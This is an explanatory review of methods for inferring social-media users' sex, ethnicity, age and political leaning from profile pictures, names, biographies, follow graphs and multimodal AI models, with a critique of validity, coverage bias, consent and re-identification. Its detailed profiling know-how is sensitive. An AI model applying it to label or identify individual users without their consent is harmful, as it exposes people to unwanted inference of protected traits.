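# Inferring the sex, ethnicity and politics of social-media users from photos and follow graphs: validity, consent and re-identification

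## Why researchers guess users' traits, and how such a study works

Trait inference means estimating a characteristic that a social-media user has not stated, such as sex, ethnicity, age or political leaning, from other data about that user. Researchers use what the account displays, such as a name, profile picture, self-description and posts, as well as the follow graph, the record of which accounts follow which others. Political scientists and public-health researchers infer traits mostly to learn who is posting on platforms that do not publish who their users are.

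Twitter (now X) is the standard case because it let people sign up without giving their sex or age. In *Less is more?*, the political scientist Barberá (2016) describes how missing information of this kind limits research in his field. A pollster whose sample has too few Republicans can give each one more weight until the sample matches the population, but this method, called post-stratification, works only if the pollster knows which respondents are Republicans. Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to each. For example, researchers can't test whether Republicans began to write more about immigration in 2015 without first identifying the writers' parties.

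Researchers need to know who wrote the posts they study because social-media users are not a cross-section of the public, and the people who post on a given subject are not a cross-section of users. Surveys can describe a platform's users, as Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) does from a survey of 5,511 US adults, but they don't show who wrote a particular set of posts. In *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research*, Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) studied 36,085 tweets about symptoms of food poisoning. Inferring sex from users' names alone, they estimated that women made up 57% of those who had posted from Los Angeles County, where the census counts about as many men as women. In their own survey of 1,649 Twitter users, 38% of women and 25% of men said that they tweet about their health. If a health department used the tweets to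 map illness, the map would therefore partly reflect who talks about being ill.

In *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017), the same group reviewed the methods. They first found 60 studies, of which 47 predicted gender, 29 age and 13 race or ethnicity; some predicted more than one. An updated search brought the total to 91, 57 of which used Twitter data. Most of the 91 trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort users into categories. Eleven matched names or other details to outside sources such as census data, and only five relied on faces.

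### One study from start to finish

*Deciphering the 2016 U.S. Presidential Campaign in the Twitter Sphere* (Wang, Li and Luo, 2016), an early face study, shows the whole sequence in a few pages. It compares Donald Trump's Twitter followers with Hillary Clinton's while both candidates were running for their parties' nominations.

Between 17 September and 22 December 2015, the researchers recorded how many followers each candidate had and collected individual followers' user names, locations, profile pictures and follower counts. They gathered 28,771 pictures from Clinton's followers, 29,520 from Trump's, and 20,000 each from those of Bernie Sanders and Ben Carson. The study's only political information came from the follow graph, so a person counted as a "Clintonist" or a "Trumpist" because he or she followed that candidate's account. MIT Technology Review's *Twitter Facial Analysis Reveals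 Demographics of Presidential Campaign Followers* reported 5.7 million followers for Clinton and seven million for Trump, so the pictures covered roughly one in 200 of Clinton's followers and one in 240 of Trump's.

To infer traits from the pictures, Wang and his co-authors ran face-detection software over them, discarded images with no detected face, kept the largest face where there were several, and dropped small files. This filtering affects which users end up in the sample. Another team, whose work Cesare and colleagues reviewed, found a detectable face in only 49% of 346,050 Twitter accounts, so a study of faces can miss half the users.

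To infer sex and race, the Rochester group trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on MORPH, a database of 55,134 face photographs labelled by sex, race and age. MORPH contained only 154 Asian faces, so they dropped that category and kept white, black and Hispanic. The classifier could therefore label an Asian follower only as one of those three. They lacked suitable training data for age, so they used Face++, a commercial face-analysis service. They used an account's follower count as a measure of its owner's social status.

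Researchers then test their inferences against ground truth, the labels they treat as correct. Ground truth can be the user's own answer, an official record or an annotator's judgement. Wang and his co-authors used MORPH's labels. On MORPH photographs held back from training, their classifier reached a mean average precision (a score for how well it ranks true members of a category above the rest) of 99.8% for sex and 95.6% for race. They did not report a test on Twitter pictures, which people choose, crop and filter as they like, so the rate at which the classifier mislabelled actual followers is unknown.

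Weak validation was common at the time. Of the studies that Cesare and colleagues reviewed, six inferred race or ethnicity from profile details alone, and none of the six reported how well its method performed. Some others used the output of face-recognition software as ground truth, which amounts to checking one guess against another. Barberá instead matched accounts to public voter registration records by name and place, which gave him officially recorded traits for about 200,000 users.

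With labels in hand, the analysis is ordinary statistics. Some studies run regressions; the Rochester group compared shares with a score test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of, say, women in the two groups, p is the share in both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A z further from zero than about 2 is conventionally significant. For women z was −0.11, so there was no significant difference; the classifier labelled about 45% of each candidate's followers female. Clinton's followers were more often black (z = 17.1) or Hispanic (10.1) and less often white (−20.7). They were also more likely to be between 18 and 40 (8.9), and less likely to be over 40 (−9.1) or under 18 (−3.1).

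A z value can be large even when the difference between groups is not. If every image entered the test, −20.7 corresponds to a difference of at most 8.6 percentage points, and the −3.1 for under-18s to at most 1.3. The formula also treats every label as correct, so the z value doesn't account for any errors the classifier made on Twitter pictures. With groups this big, a modest difference in error between two sets of followers could look like a difference between the followers themselves.

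In the published paper, the team concluded that Clinton's followers were more racially diverse, that no "gender affinity effect" drew women to her account, and that Trump had "strong female support". The last claim goes well beyond the data. As Vice pointed out, following is not necessarily support, especially in Trump's case, because his account also entertained his detractors. In the same article, Vice wrote that the 45% figure for Clinton confirmed gender affinity, the opposite of what the researchers had found. The group later studied people who had stopped following the candidates, and in *Voting with Feet* (2016) they described those who left Clinton as predominantly young and female, again using profile pictures.

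### What the method offers

Barberá's study shows what a more careful design can do. He drew a random panel of 500,000 US accounts, collected 227 million of their tweets from January 2015 to August 2016, and inferred each user's traits from the public figures and media outlets they followed. Classifiers that also used the text of the tweets did slightly better for most traits, but he set them aside because he wanted to study the tweets themselves. If the word "obama" helps to classify a user as a Democrat, then finding that Democrats mention Obama more often would be circular.

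The panel let him follow the same people through a campaign without choosing keywords in advance, which polls cannot do and most Twitter studies had not done. Mentions of immigration rose after Trump entered the race in June 2015, largely among users labelled Republican. He also used the panel to examine support for the Black Lives Matter movement by group, a subject on which people may not be candid with an interviewer. This method costs little compared with a survey, doesn't require anyone to answer questions, and produces weekly results at a time when fewer people respond to polls.

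By his own figures, about 83% of the panel never used any of his keywords for seven political issues, so the political talk he measured came from a minority. His party classifier was right only about half the time. That is better than the 38% he would have got by always guessing the largest category, but it is weak support for a statement about what Republicans did.

In public health, fairness is part of the reason for inferring traits. Agencies already use social-media data to track disease, and if some groups are missing from the data, agencies will overlook them too. Cesare and her co-authors argue that inferring users' traits lets researchers notice these gaps and correct for them. A group average needs less precision than a judgement about one person, and researchers can publish it without naming anyone.

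### How access to the data has changed

Most of these studies depended on free application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs request data from a platform. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) traces how platforms restricted this access. Facebook restricted its main interface in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the political use of its users' data. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Reddit introduced similar restrictions. In 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. X's paid interface cost $5,000 a month for one million tweets. At that rate, Barberá's 227 million tweets would take about 19 years to collect and cost more than $1.1 million.

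Several ways of collecting data have replaced the free interfaces. Many researchers now scrape, running programs that copy what web pages display. Scraping still yields photographs and posts on a large scale, but its legal status is uncertain. In data donation, users request their own records from a platform and give them to a researcher. Donors consent before the researcher receives their data, and the researcher can ask them for their sex, age and party, which removes much of the need to guess. However, the samples are smaller and made up of volunteers.

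Researchers can also seek data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms, those with over 45 million EU users, to give them access (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). This route has worked poorly so far. Of 31 applications to X that respondents reported to Mimizuka and colleagues, the company had accepted nine and refused nine; TikTok had accepted none of 21. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave it six months to carry the plan out (Executive Digest 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*). In Britain, a taskforce has recommended clearer guidance on scraping, standard procedures for data donation and a new statutory body to manage researchers' access (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report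 on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, who led the writing of the taskforce's report, argues that the routes complement each other and that none will be enough alone (2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Language models that can browse the web can let researchers skip these steps. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only X usernames and asked them to choose each user's sex, age group, social class and political leaning from fixed lists. They had good ground truth from 1,384 people who had answered those questions in a 2018 survey and volunteered their usernames. Sex was the easiest trait to infer and politics the hardest. Both models passed 50% accuracy on every trait, except that o3 did not on politics. The team compared accuracy with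 random chance, which is a lenient standard because they had merged three of the five answers on class, and three of the five on politics, into a single middle category for each trait that probably held most people.

The biggest change is in who can do this. The 2016 study required a trained network, a face database and months of collection, whereas a browsing model needs a username and a one-sentence instruction. Researchers also cannot see the model's intermediate steps, so they may not know whether a label came from a photograph, a name or a post. In a separate test on accounts the team had created, the models still returned answers after X had suspended an account and left only its name and picture visible. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that companies restrict the capability in public products and keep it for approved research. Work on the method continues, and *Demographic Inference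 from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) benchmarks models that can handle images as well as text.

### What a reader should ask of such a study

The Trump and Clinton paper leaves open most of the questions a reader would have about any study of this kind, including whether the labels are accurate on the photos people actually post, whether they are equally accurate for each group, and whether they measure what the researchers claim. A network trained on MORPH's categories estimates how a face looks to an outside observer, which may differ from how the person would describe their own sex or race. Following a candidate is weak evidence of voting for them.

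A set of profile pictures with locations and inferred traits attached might allow someone to identify a follower, even after a researcher deletes the names. The followers also did not agree to any of this. Wang and his co-authors describe no contact with them, and the age software placed some of them under 18.

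## Sex, age and ethnicity from profile pictures

Software that labels a profile picture finds a face, converts it into numbers, calculates a probability for each possible label, and keeps the most probable label if its probability is high enough. Each of these four steps can exclude users or add errors. In the 2010s researchers mostly used commercial services for all four. Later systems added the user's name and biography, and researchers now also give pictures to general-purpose AI models.

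### From picture to label

A face detector draws a box around each face it finds in the image. The software crops the picture to the box and rescales it to a fixed size. If the detector finds no face, researchers usually exclude the user from the study.

A neural network then converts the cropped image into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Similar images get similar lists, although no single number stands for a beard or a skin tone. A smaller program, the classifier, learns which lists go with which label. For example, *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms* (2025) computed embeddings with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. It then used 80,000 profile pictures of men and 80,000 of women to train a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups.

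The classifier gives each label a score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the score for label k, and the sum runs over all possible labels. If "male" scores 2.0 and "female" 0.5, the probabilities are 82% and 18%. A researcher using a 50% threshold records this user as male, while one using a 90% threshold leaves the user unlabelled. A higher threshold usually makes the remaining labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the coverage, which is the share of users who received a label.

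The probabilities always add up to 100%, even for a person who fits none of the labels. A service that offers only Asian, Black and White will divide the full 100% among those three for a Hispanic user. The probabilities match the true rate of correct answers only if the classifier is well calibrated, and a researcher can't know that without checking it on similar pictures.

Classifiers do very well on clean test photographs. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on embeddings from several AI models to sort faces into four ethnic groups. The best was right 95.84% of the time on people who were not in its training data. But every test image showed the face of someone from one of those four groups, whereas a profile picture may show no face or a person from another group.

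### Commercial face services

Face++, which supplied the ages in the Trump and Clinton study, was the usual choice for this work. It takes the web address of a picture and returns an estimated age, a male or female label, and one of three race labels (White, Black or Asian) for each face. It was also cheap. *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) listed a price of $0.0001 per image, or $200 for two million pictures. An and Weber, in *#greysanatomy versus #yankees*, used face-analysis software on the profile pictures of 350,000 New York Twitter users to compare the hashtags that different groups used.

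The largest of these studies, *White, Man, and Highly Followed* (Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto, 2017), examined inequality by testing whether users' gender and race were associated with their follower counts. The researchers started from a 1% sample of all tweets posted from July to September 2016, which contained about 50 million accounts, and used time zones and location text to pick out 6,286,477 that were probably American. In December they collected the profile pictures, discarding the 69% of accounts whose users had no picture or had changed it since the summer. They sent the remaining 1,968,643 pictures to Face++ and kept the 1,670,863 in which it found exactly one face, about 27% of the probably American accounts.

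Face++ labelled 53% of these users female, but men made up 57% of the 1% with the most followers. Men outnumbered women until the researchers extended the list to the top 14%. They compared this with the "glass ceiling" women face in companies. They also found that users labelled White had an advantage over those labelled Black or Asian.

Messias and colleagues did not check the Face++ labels against anything users had said about themselves. They cited the average confidence Face++ gave its own labels, 95% for gender and 86% for race. They also cited an earlier study in which people labelled random Twitter pictures, with an agreement score (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) of 1.0 for gender and 0.865 for race. That score measures how far the annotators agreed with one another, not how often the Face++ labels matched theirs.

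Face++ classified 18% of the users as Asian, about three times the Asian share of the US population, which gives some reason to doubt its race labels. Asian Americans may have been unusually active on Twitter, or the software may have misclassified other people, including some Hispanic users, as Asian. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Jung, An and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, ran the face-analysis software Face++ on the profile pictures of 10,309 Twitter users who had retweeted or replied to a large media company, then checked thousands of the pictures by hand. Face++ found at least one face in 34.6% of the pictures and exactly one in 30.8%. A quarter of the users with single-face pictures had changed them before the annotators checked them. Of the 2,402 pictures that remained, 2,039 (85%) showed one person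 who could plausibly have been the account holder. The others included 180 pictures of several people, 121 of characters such as Superman, and 62 of celebrities or memes. For those users, the software would return the sex, age and race of somebody else.

If the same proportion holds for the pictures that had changed, Face++ found a usable face for about 26% of the accounts. The team concluded that automatic face recognition was a "problematic" way to infer demographics, regardless of its accuracy on test collections.

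Their later comparison tested how accurate the labels are once the software has found a face. It set Face++ against services from IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. The team drew 1,000 Twitter pictures at random and asked three crowd workers about each. All three agreed on the person's gender in 592 pictures and on an age band in only 165. The rest showed no face or several, or the workers disagreed. From these the team used 373 pictures to test gender and 94 to test age. The share of correct answers was as follows:

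| Service | Gender (373 Twitter pictures) | Age band (94 Twitter pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 93% | 41% |
| IBM | 78% | 36% |
| Amazon | 98% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 99% | 66% |

These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. The test used only pictures on which three strangers agreed, which are easier than average, so it left out the cases in which software is most likely to fail. Face++ also found a face in every test picture, compared with about a third of those in the earlier sample. That suggests the team chose pictures that Face++ could already handle, although they don't say so. Only Face++ offered race labels, and the test of those was weaker still. It used 100 clear photographs of celebrities, a third of them white, a third black and a third Asian, and included no ordinary Twitter users. Face++ was right on 93% of the photographs.

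Mancosu and Bobba (2019), in *Using deep-learning algorithms to derive basic characteristics of social media users*, applied a face-recognition algorithm to the Facebook pictures of people who had interacted with British political parties in the two weeks before the Brexit referendum. They estimated only age and gender, and judged the algorithm reliable enough to check surveys and to study people whom surveys miss.

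### Users whose pictures show no face

A face-based study excludes users whose picture shows a cartoon, a dog or a landscape, and it also loses many who do show themselves. Jung and colleagues examined 2,488 of the pictures in which Face++ had found no face and judged that 688 (28%) were most likely pictures of the account holder. In 250 of these, the person showed only half of the face. Another 121 wore glasses, 85 wore sunglasses, 50 appeared very small, and 36 had their backs to the camera. In 59 pictures the annotators saw a complete face and found no obvious reason for the failure.

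Scaled up to the whole sample, those figures imply that about 44% of the accounts showed their owner and that Face++ captured about three in five of these. This rough estimate separates the people better software can recover, such as those in sunglasses, from those it can't because they chose not to appear.

The size of the loss also varies a great deal between studies, so a researcher planning a new study can't rely on the coverage rate from an earlier one. Using the same software, Messias and colleagues found exactly one face in 85% of the pictures they submitted, while Jung and colleagues found one in 31%. Messias and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but part of it may arise because they first removed accounts without a picture and because the two samples came from different audiences.

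Missing users would do little harm if they resembled the rest. If they don't, the result is wrong even when every label is right. Suppose that a share π of accounts belongs to women, that women show a detectable face at rate a, and that men do so at rate b. The share of women among the users with labels is then:

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

If a platform has equal numbers of men and women, but only 40% of the women and 30% of the men have a profile picture that can be classified, even a perfect classifier would give an estimate of 57% women. Collecting ten million more pictures would not bring that estimate closer to 50%.

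To correct it, a researcher would need to know a and b, and therefore the sex of people who show no face. First names offer a partial check. If users with and without a face have the same mix of male and female names, leaving out the faceless users probably does not bias the estimate for sex. Age and ethnicity are harder to check because names carry less information about them. Hao Yang and colleagues, in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, suggest that younger users may prefer anime, gaming or pop-culture images, and older ones landscapes or family photographs. They offer this as theory and do not measure it. If they are right, a face-only sample underrepresents young and old people with these habits, by an amount that depends on how common the habits are on the platform.

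Highly followed accounts probably also show a face more often, since journalists and politicians have a professional reason to use a portrait and anonymous users have reasons not to. Messias and colleagues measured follower gaps only among people who show their faces, so the gaps may be larger or smaller among everybody else.

### M3: adding the name and the biography

*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) presents M3, a multimodal, multilingual and multi-attribute model. M3 uses the username, screen name and short biography as well as the profile picture, because an account usually still has a name when its picture is no help. It labels the user as male or female, assigns one of four age bands (18 and under, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, 40 and over), and predicts whether the account belongs to an organisation.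 It works in 32 languages but does not label ethnicity. The team chose traits that censuses report across Europe because they wanted to reweight Twitter users to match national populations.

M3 doesn't use tweets, because many users appear only once in a sample of the Twitter stream and there is often little text to work with. This also avoids the circularity that worried Barberá.

The model processes the picture with a convolutional network called DenseNet and the text fields with three separate networks, which work one character at a time in both directions. Using characters instead of whole words keeps the vocabulary small enough for 32 languages. The model also attaches a language code to each character, because the same letters can mean different things in different languages. Further layers combine the four results into the three outputs.

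The team trained each part separately, then trained them together using a technique they called modality dropout. For each training example, every input had a one in four chance of being hidden. The program replaced hidden pictures with random noise and hidden text fields with a blank code. This stops M3 from depending entirely on one input and lets researchers use it on accounts where an input is missing.

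The team took most of its labelled examples from users' own biographies. They searched for phrases in five languages that reveal gender or age, such as "mother of two wonderful kids" or "26 y/o dude", and then masked the revealing words so that M3 would have to learn from the rest of the profile. This gave them 3.98 million users with a gender label and 1.2 million with an age label, most of them English-speaking. Text labels were scarce in the other languages, but faces look much the same whatever language people write in, so the team applied the picture model to 37 million unlabelled profiles. When it was at least 90% confident about a person's gender, they added that profile's text to the text model's training data. They also translated biographies word by word with bilingual dictionaries, and kept a translation only if at least 80% of the words had an entry.

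This scheme risks training the text model on the picture model's mistakes. On the multilingual test, however, it raised the F1 score for gender from 0.875 to 0.915. F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, with recall, the share of a group's true members that the model finds. The team averaged F1 over the categories so that good results on a large group could not hide poor results on a small one.

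They also removed inputs from the finished model to see how much each contributed. On the mostly English profiles, the gender score was 0.918 with all inputs, 0.905 without the picture and 0.743 without the text, so the picture was a much weaker source than the text. This test favours text because everyone in it had written something revealing in a biography, although the model could not use the revealing words. On the 32-language test set the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.862 without the picture and 0.837 without the text.

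M3 returned an answer for more pictures than Face++ or Microsoft did, partly because it had learned to use things other than faces. For example, the team says it associates certain sports with men. This helps when a picture shows no face, but it also means the model's errors will tend to follow stereotypes. A woman whose profile picture shows a football will more often be labelled male than one whose picture shows her face.

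Age remained difficult. M3 scored 0.522 on the mostly English profiles and 0.425 on the multilingual ones, where random guessing would score about 0.2. People also found age hard to judge. Three annotators labelled each profile in the multilingual test, and the team kept a label if at least two agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.81 for gender and only 0.57 for age.

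Identifying organisations is useful in itself because about a tenth of Twitter accounts belong to companies, clubs or public services. A study that relies on faces can easily count a firm as a person if the firm's account displays a portrait. In a test on 18,587 accounts, M3 correctly identified 81% of the organisations and 99% of the people. The next best system identified 64% of the organisations.

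### General-purpose models

M3 needed millions of labelled examples and weeks of engineering. A multimodal foundation model, a general AI system that accepts both text and images, needs only an instruction. Yang and colleagues tested what such a model can do with more and more of a profile. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a user's names, then added the biography, then one tweet, then two more, and finally the profile picture. The instructions told it to reason step by step about the clues and then to choose from fixed lists: two genders, five racial or ethnic groups and six age bands. It could also answer "unknown". The share of correct answers was as follows:

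| Information given | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Age band | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 94% | 69% | 35% | 23% |
| + biography | 94% | 72% | 44% | 30% |
| + one tweet | 95% | 77% | 51% | 40% |
| + two more tweets | 97% | 80% | 52% | 41% |
| + profile picture | 98% | 85% | 58% | 49% |

The name alone was nearly enough to infer gender, and the rest of the profile added four points. It helped considerably more with ethnicity, and most with age. With the picture included, the estimated age was still off by 5.5 years on average.

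The last column matters most for studies that compare small groups, such as young black women with older white men. All three traits were right for only about half the users, although the least accurate trait was right for 58%. Multiplying the three separate rates (0.98 × 0.85 × 0.58) gives 0.48, almost exactly the observed figure, so the errors seem to be roughly independent rather than concentrated among a few users who are hard to classify. Each additional trait used to define a group will therefore further reduce the share of users placed correctly.

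Yang and colleagues also compared the approach with older systems on the same profiles. With names, biography and picture, it reached 98% for gender, against 94% for M3. For age, which they merged into M3's bands, it reached 66%, against 51% for M3.

These numbers are weak evidence about ordinary accounts because of how the study chose its profiles. The team found users by searching X for posts such as "it's my birthday" or "turning 25", and kept only US-based, mostly English-language accounts with clear evidence of age, gender and race. They replaced ambiguous or inconsistent accounts, which make up a large part of a real sample of users.

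The ground truth came from annotators, not from the users. They judged gender from pronouns, first names and selfies, race chiefly from how people looked in their selfies, and age mostly from birthday posts. The model then received the names and the picture. When GPT-5 infers "female" from a first name that the annotators also used, agreement is close to guaranteed. The 85% for ethnicity is likewise a rate of agreement between a model and annotators who looked at the same person's photographs, and it can differ from how often the model matches people's own descriptions of their ethnicity.

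The effect of the picture is also uncertain, because the team changed models when they added it. They reported that they could not send images to GPT-5 through its API, so they used the older GPT-4o for the final row. The rise from 80% to 85% for ethnicity could therefore come from the picture, the change of model, or both. GPT-4o was presumably the weaker model, in which case the picture would add more than five points, but the design can't establish this.

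The test set was also small. The paper reports 263 profiles, though it states earlier that the team labelled only 120 of them to evaluate accuracy. Even with 263, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Only 28 of the profiles belonged to Asian users, so a single mistake changes the accuracy for that group by almost four points.

The threshold is also a problem because GPT-5 had to give one confidence figure for the whole answer, not one for each trait. In an example from Yang and colleagues, it received only a name and answered female, 25 to 34 and White, with a confidence of 0.75. In its explanation, it rated the evidence as moderately strong for gender and weak to moderate for race. A researcher who set the threshold at 0.7 would have accepted all three labels. The paper also doesn't report how often the model answered "unknown", so the model's coverage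 is unclear.

*Polarization by Default* (2026) deals with unreliable answers by using two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The researchers gave both models a Twitter user's biography and up to 20 posts, and recorded a trait only if both returned the same label. Otherwise the user stayed "unknown". The models agreed 79% of the time with biographies and 70% without them. The team left out Bluesky and Reddit because, without a biography, this procedure could determine whether someone belonged to a minority in only about 30% of cases. The rule reduces false labels, but it cannot catch an error that both models share, and it again leaves users out of the analysis, in this case people who write little about themselves.

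Some models also often misclassify ethnicity from photographs. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several open models on labelled faces. LaViDa-Dream classified 63% of Latino faces and 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. MMaDA-MixCoT classified no Latino faces correctly when the pictures were cropped close to the face. These systems are smaller than GPT-5, so the figures don't predict how the best models would perform, but they do show that one model's accuracy can't be assumed to hold for another.

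### Tests against users' own answers

Alizadeh and colleagues ran two tests of browsing models that started from only a username, one on accounts they had invented and one on their survey respondents' accounts.

For the first test, researchers created 48 accounts, one for every combination of four age groups, two genders, two political leanings and three social classes. GPT-4o produced 30 tweets, a biography and a profile picture for each, and research assistants posted the tweets over 15 days. The team kept the accounts private to limit contact with real users, then opened them for 24 hours at the end. X suspended 21, mostly after they became public, leaving 27. With the best-performing style of instruction, GPT-4o and o3 each inferred gender with 93% accuracy. The third model, a version of Meta's Llama with web access, labeled no accounts female.

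This test is fairly easy because GPT-4o had written the tweets to fit a stated age and sex, which it then had to infer from them. The accounts were two weeks old and had no network of friends, which makes the task harder.

The invented accounts let the team change one thing at a time. All three models labelled gender more accurately when an account had a profile picture. GPT-4o and o3 failed to identify social class for any account without a picture. The GPT models generally did better on accounts that followed 25 others, chosen to suit their supposed politics, than on accounts that followed nobody. However, none of these differences was statistically significant, and with only 27 accounts, a single account changes accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The team had also planned to test accounts without a biography, but X suspended all 16 of them.

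The models were about as accurate on gender and politics for suspended accounts, where they had only a name and a picture, as they were for live accounts. Alizadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models infer gender mainly from first and last names. It also means that the models give the same kind of label whether they have years of posts or almost nothing to draw on. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* reports a similar pattern in separate research, where models inferred nationality or language from a name alone.

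The team's second test used the same style of instruction on the 1,384 survey respondents. GPT-4o matched the respondents' self-reported gender 78% of the time and o3 79%. About 55% of the original survey's respondents were women, so both models did much better than always guessing "female", but they fell about 20 points short of the 98% that Yang and colleagues reported.

Several things could explain the gap. The survey respondents were ordinary users, not chosen for clear profiles, and they supplied their own labels. They came from Britain, the US, Canada, Spain, Italy, Portugal and other countries. The models also had to find each profile on the web, and some may have answered without retrieving much of it. The study doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the 20-point gap, but for a researcher with a random list of usernames, 78% is the more realistic of the two figures.

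GPT-4o got 72% of ages right and o3 90%, but these results look better than they are. The categories were 13 to 18, 19 to 24, 25 to 64, and 65 and over, and the median respondent was 33, so a program that always answered "25 to 64" would have done well. For social class and politics, the team had merged the middle answers. GPT-4o scored 88% on class and 59% on politics, and o3 scored 65% and 42%.

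Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the team gave GPT-4o a link to the profile instead of the username, and changed nothing else, its accuracy for gender fell from 78% to 65%. Across the six versions of the prompt, o3's accuracy ranged from 59% to 79%. The team reported the version that had worked well across models and traits, which they could identify only because they already had the users' answers. A researcher without those answers wouldn't know which version to choose, or that the choice mattered.

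In *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Símon and Wilson built a simulated social network for more than 250 participants, had a language model guess their personal traits from what they did there, and asked them how accurate the guesses were. The participants are the right judges, but the study did not test guesses from photographs, which the team had removed from the site because their setup could process only text. Before the experiment, they also tried GPT-4o on 100 labelled Reddit posts. From a single post, it got gender right 76% of the time and age, in five bands, 41% of the time.

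Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, used a language model to extract traits and voting behaviour from the accounts of people who had posted about the candidates before the 2020 US election. They found that its labels tended to match those of human raters. As in Yang's study, the ground truth was human labels, so the agreement shows that the model can replace a human annotator but not whether the annotator was right.

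The best match between accounts and self-reports comes from *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), which examined whose posts language models would recommend. The study used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had told the polling company YouGov their gender, age, race and six other characteristics. It avoided inferred traits because they are noisy and would have brought back the problem of circularity. Running a face classifier or a multimodal model on the profile pictures of such a panel would give the missing figure, the rate at which a label from a photograph matches the person's own answer.

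## Politics and other traits from the accounts people follow

Researchers can use the accounts people follow to estimate their political leaning, age, income and ethnicity, even if they post nothing and show no face. Follows reveal these traits partly because many people prefer news and opinion that match their own views (selective exposure), and because people tend to connect with others who resemble them (homophily).

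Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (2015), adds that following an account has drawbacks for the user. Users who follow a political opponent have to read views they dislike, and each extra account takes attention away from the rest. He compares a follow with a campaign donation or a legislator's vote, which political scientists already used to place people on a left–right scale, though he grants that following demands much less of a person than either.

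Following an account helps to identify a user's group only if members of that group follow it more often than other people do. Users may resemble the accounts they follow because of group sizes alone. Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, in *Who Follows Whom?* (2026), call this "baseline" homophily and distinguish it from a preference for similar people. In their sample of American Twitter users, 84% were white, so white and black users who picked accounts at random would both follow mostly white people.

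### The ideal-point model

Barberá turned this idea into a formula. He borrowed it from research on legislatures, which uses recorded votes to estimate each member's ideal point, a position on a political scale. In his version, i is an ordinary user and j is a politician or another political account:

Pr(i follows j) = logit⁻¹(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ‖θᵢ − φⱼ‖²)

- θᵢ is the user's ideal point, and φⱼ is the account's position on the same scale.
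- ‖θᵢ − φⱼ‖² is the squared distance between them.
- γ sets how quickly the chance of a follow falls as that distance grows.
- αⱼ is the account's popularity.
- βᵢ is the user's interest in politics, which raises or lowers the chance of following any political account.
- logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%.

The researcher sees only who follows whom and has to estimate everything on the right-hand side.

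To see how follows lead to a position, suppose that γ = 1 and that there are two political accounts, one on the left at −1 and one on the right at +1, with α + β = 0 for both. Before looking at any follows, the researcher considers a user equally likely to be at −1 or +1.

A user at −1 is at no distance from the left-wing account, and follows it with probability logit⁻¹(0), or 50%. The squared distance to the right-wing account is 2² = 4, which gives a probability of logit⁻¹(−4), or 1.8%. For a user at +1, these figures are reversed. If the user follows the left-wing account and not the right-wing one, the probability of that pattern is:

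- from a user at −1: 0.5 × (1 − 0.018) = 0.491
- from a user at +1: 0.018 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.009

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user is at −1 is 0.491 / (0.491 + 0.009), or about 98%.

The result is this clear because the two accounts are far apart and neither is especially famous. A user who follows both accounts, or neither, stays at 50%. An account at 0 is equally far from both positions, so following it would not help tell them apart.

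Following a popular account is weaker evidence of a user's politics. Suppose the left-wing account is so popular that α + β = 4. Users at −1 now follow it 98% of the time, and users at +1 follow it 50% of the time. Following it raises the probability that a user is at −1 only from 50% to 66%, whereas not following it cuts that probability to about 3%. Barberá gives Barack Obama as an example of an account that many people would follow whatever their views. Without the popularity term, the model would give those follows too much weight.

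The model also assumes that a user's follows are independent of one another once it has accounted for position, popularity and interest. In the example, the two observations gave odds of about 55 to 1. A second pair of accounts at the same positions, with the same pattern of follows, would raise the odds to about 3,000 to 1. But platforms suggest accounts similar to those a user already follows. Twitter's "Who to follow" suggestions reportedly produced more than one in eight follows (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026, *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*). If someone followed a second left-wing politician because the site suggested it, that follow adds little new evidence about their politics, so the model will be overconfident.

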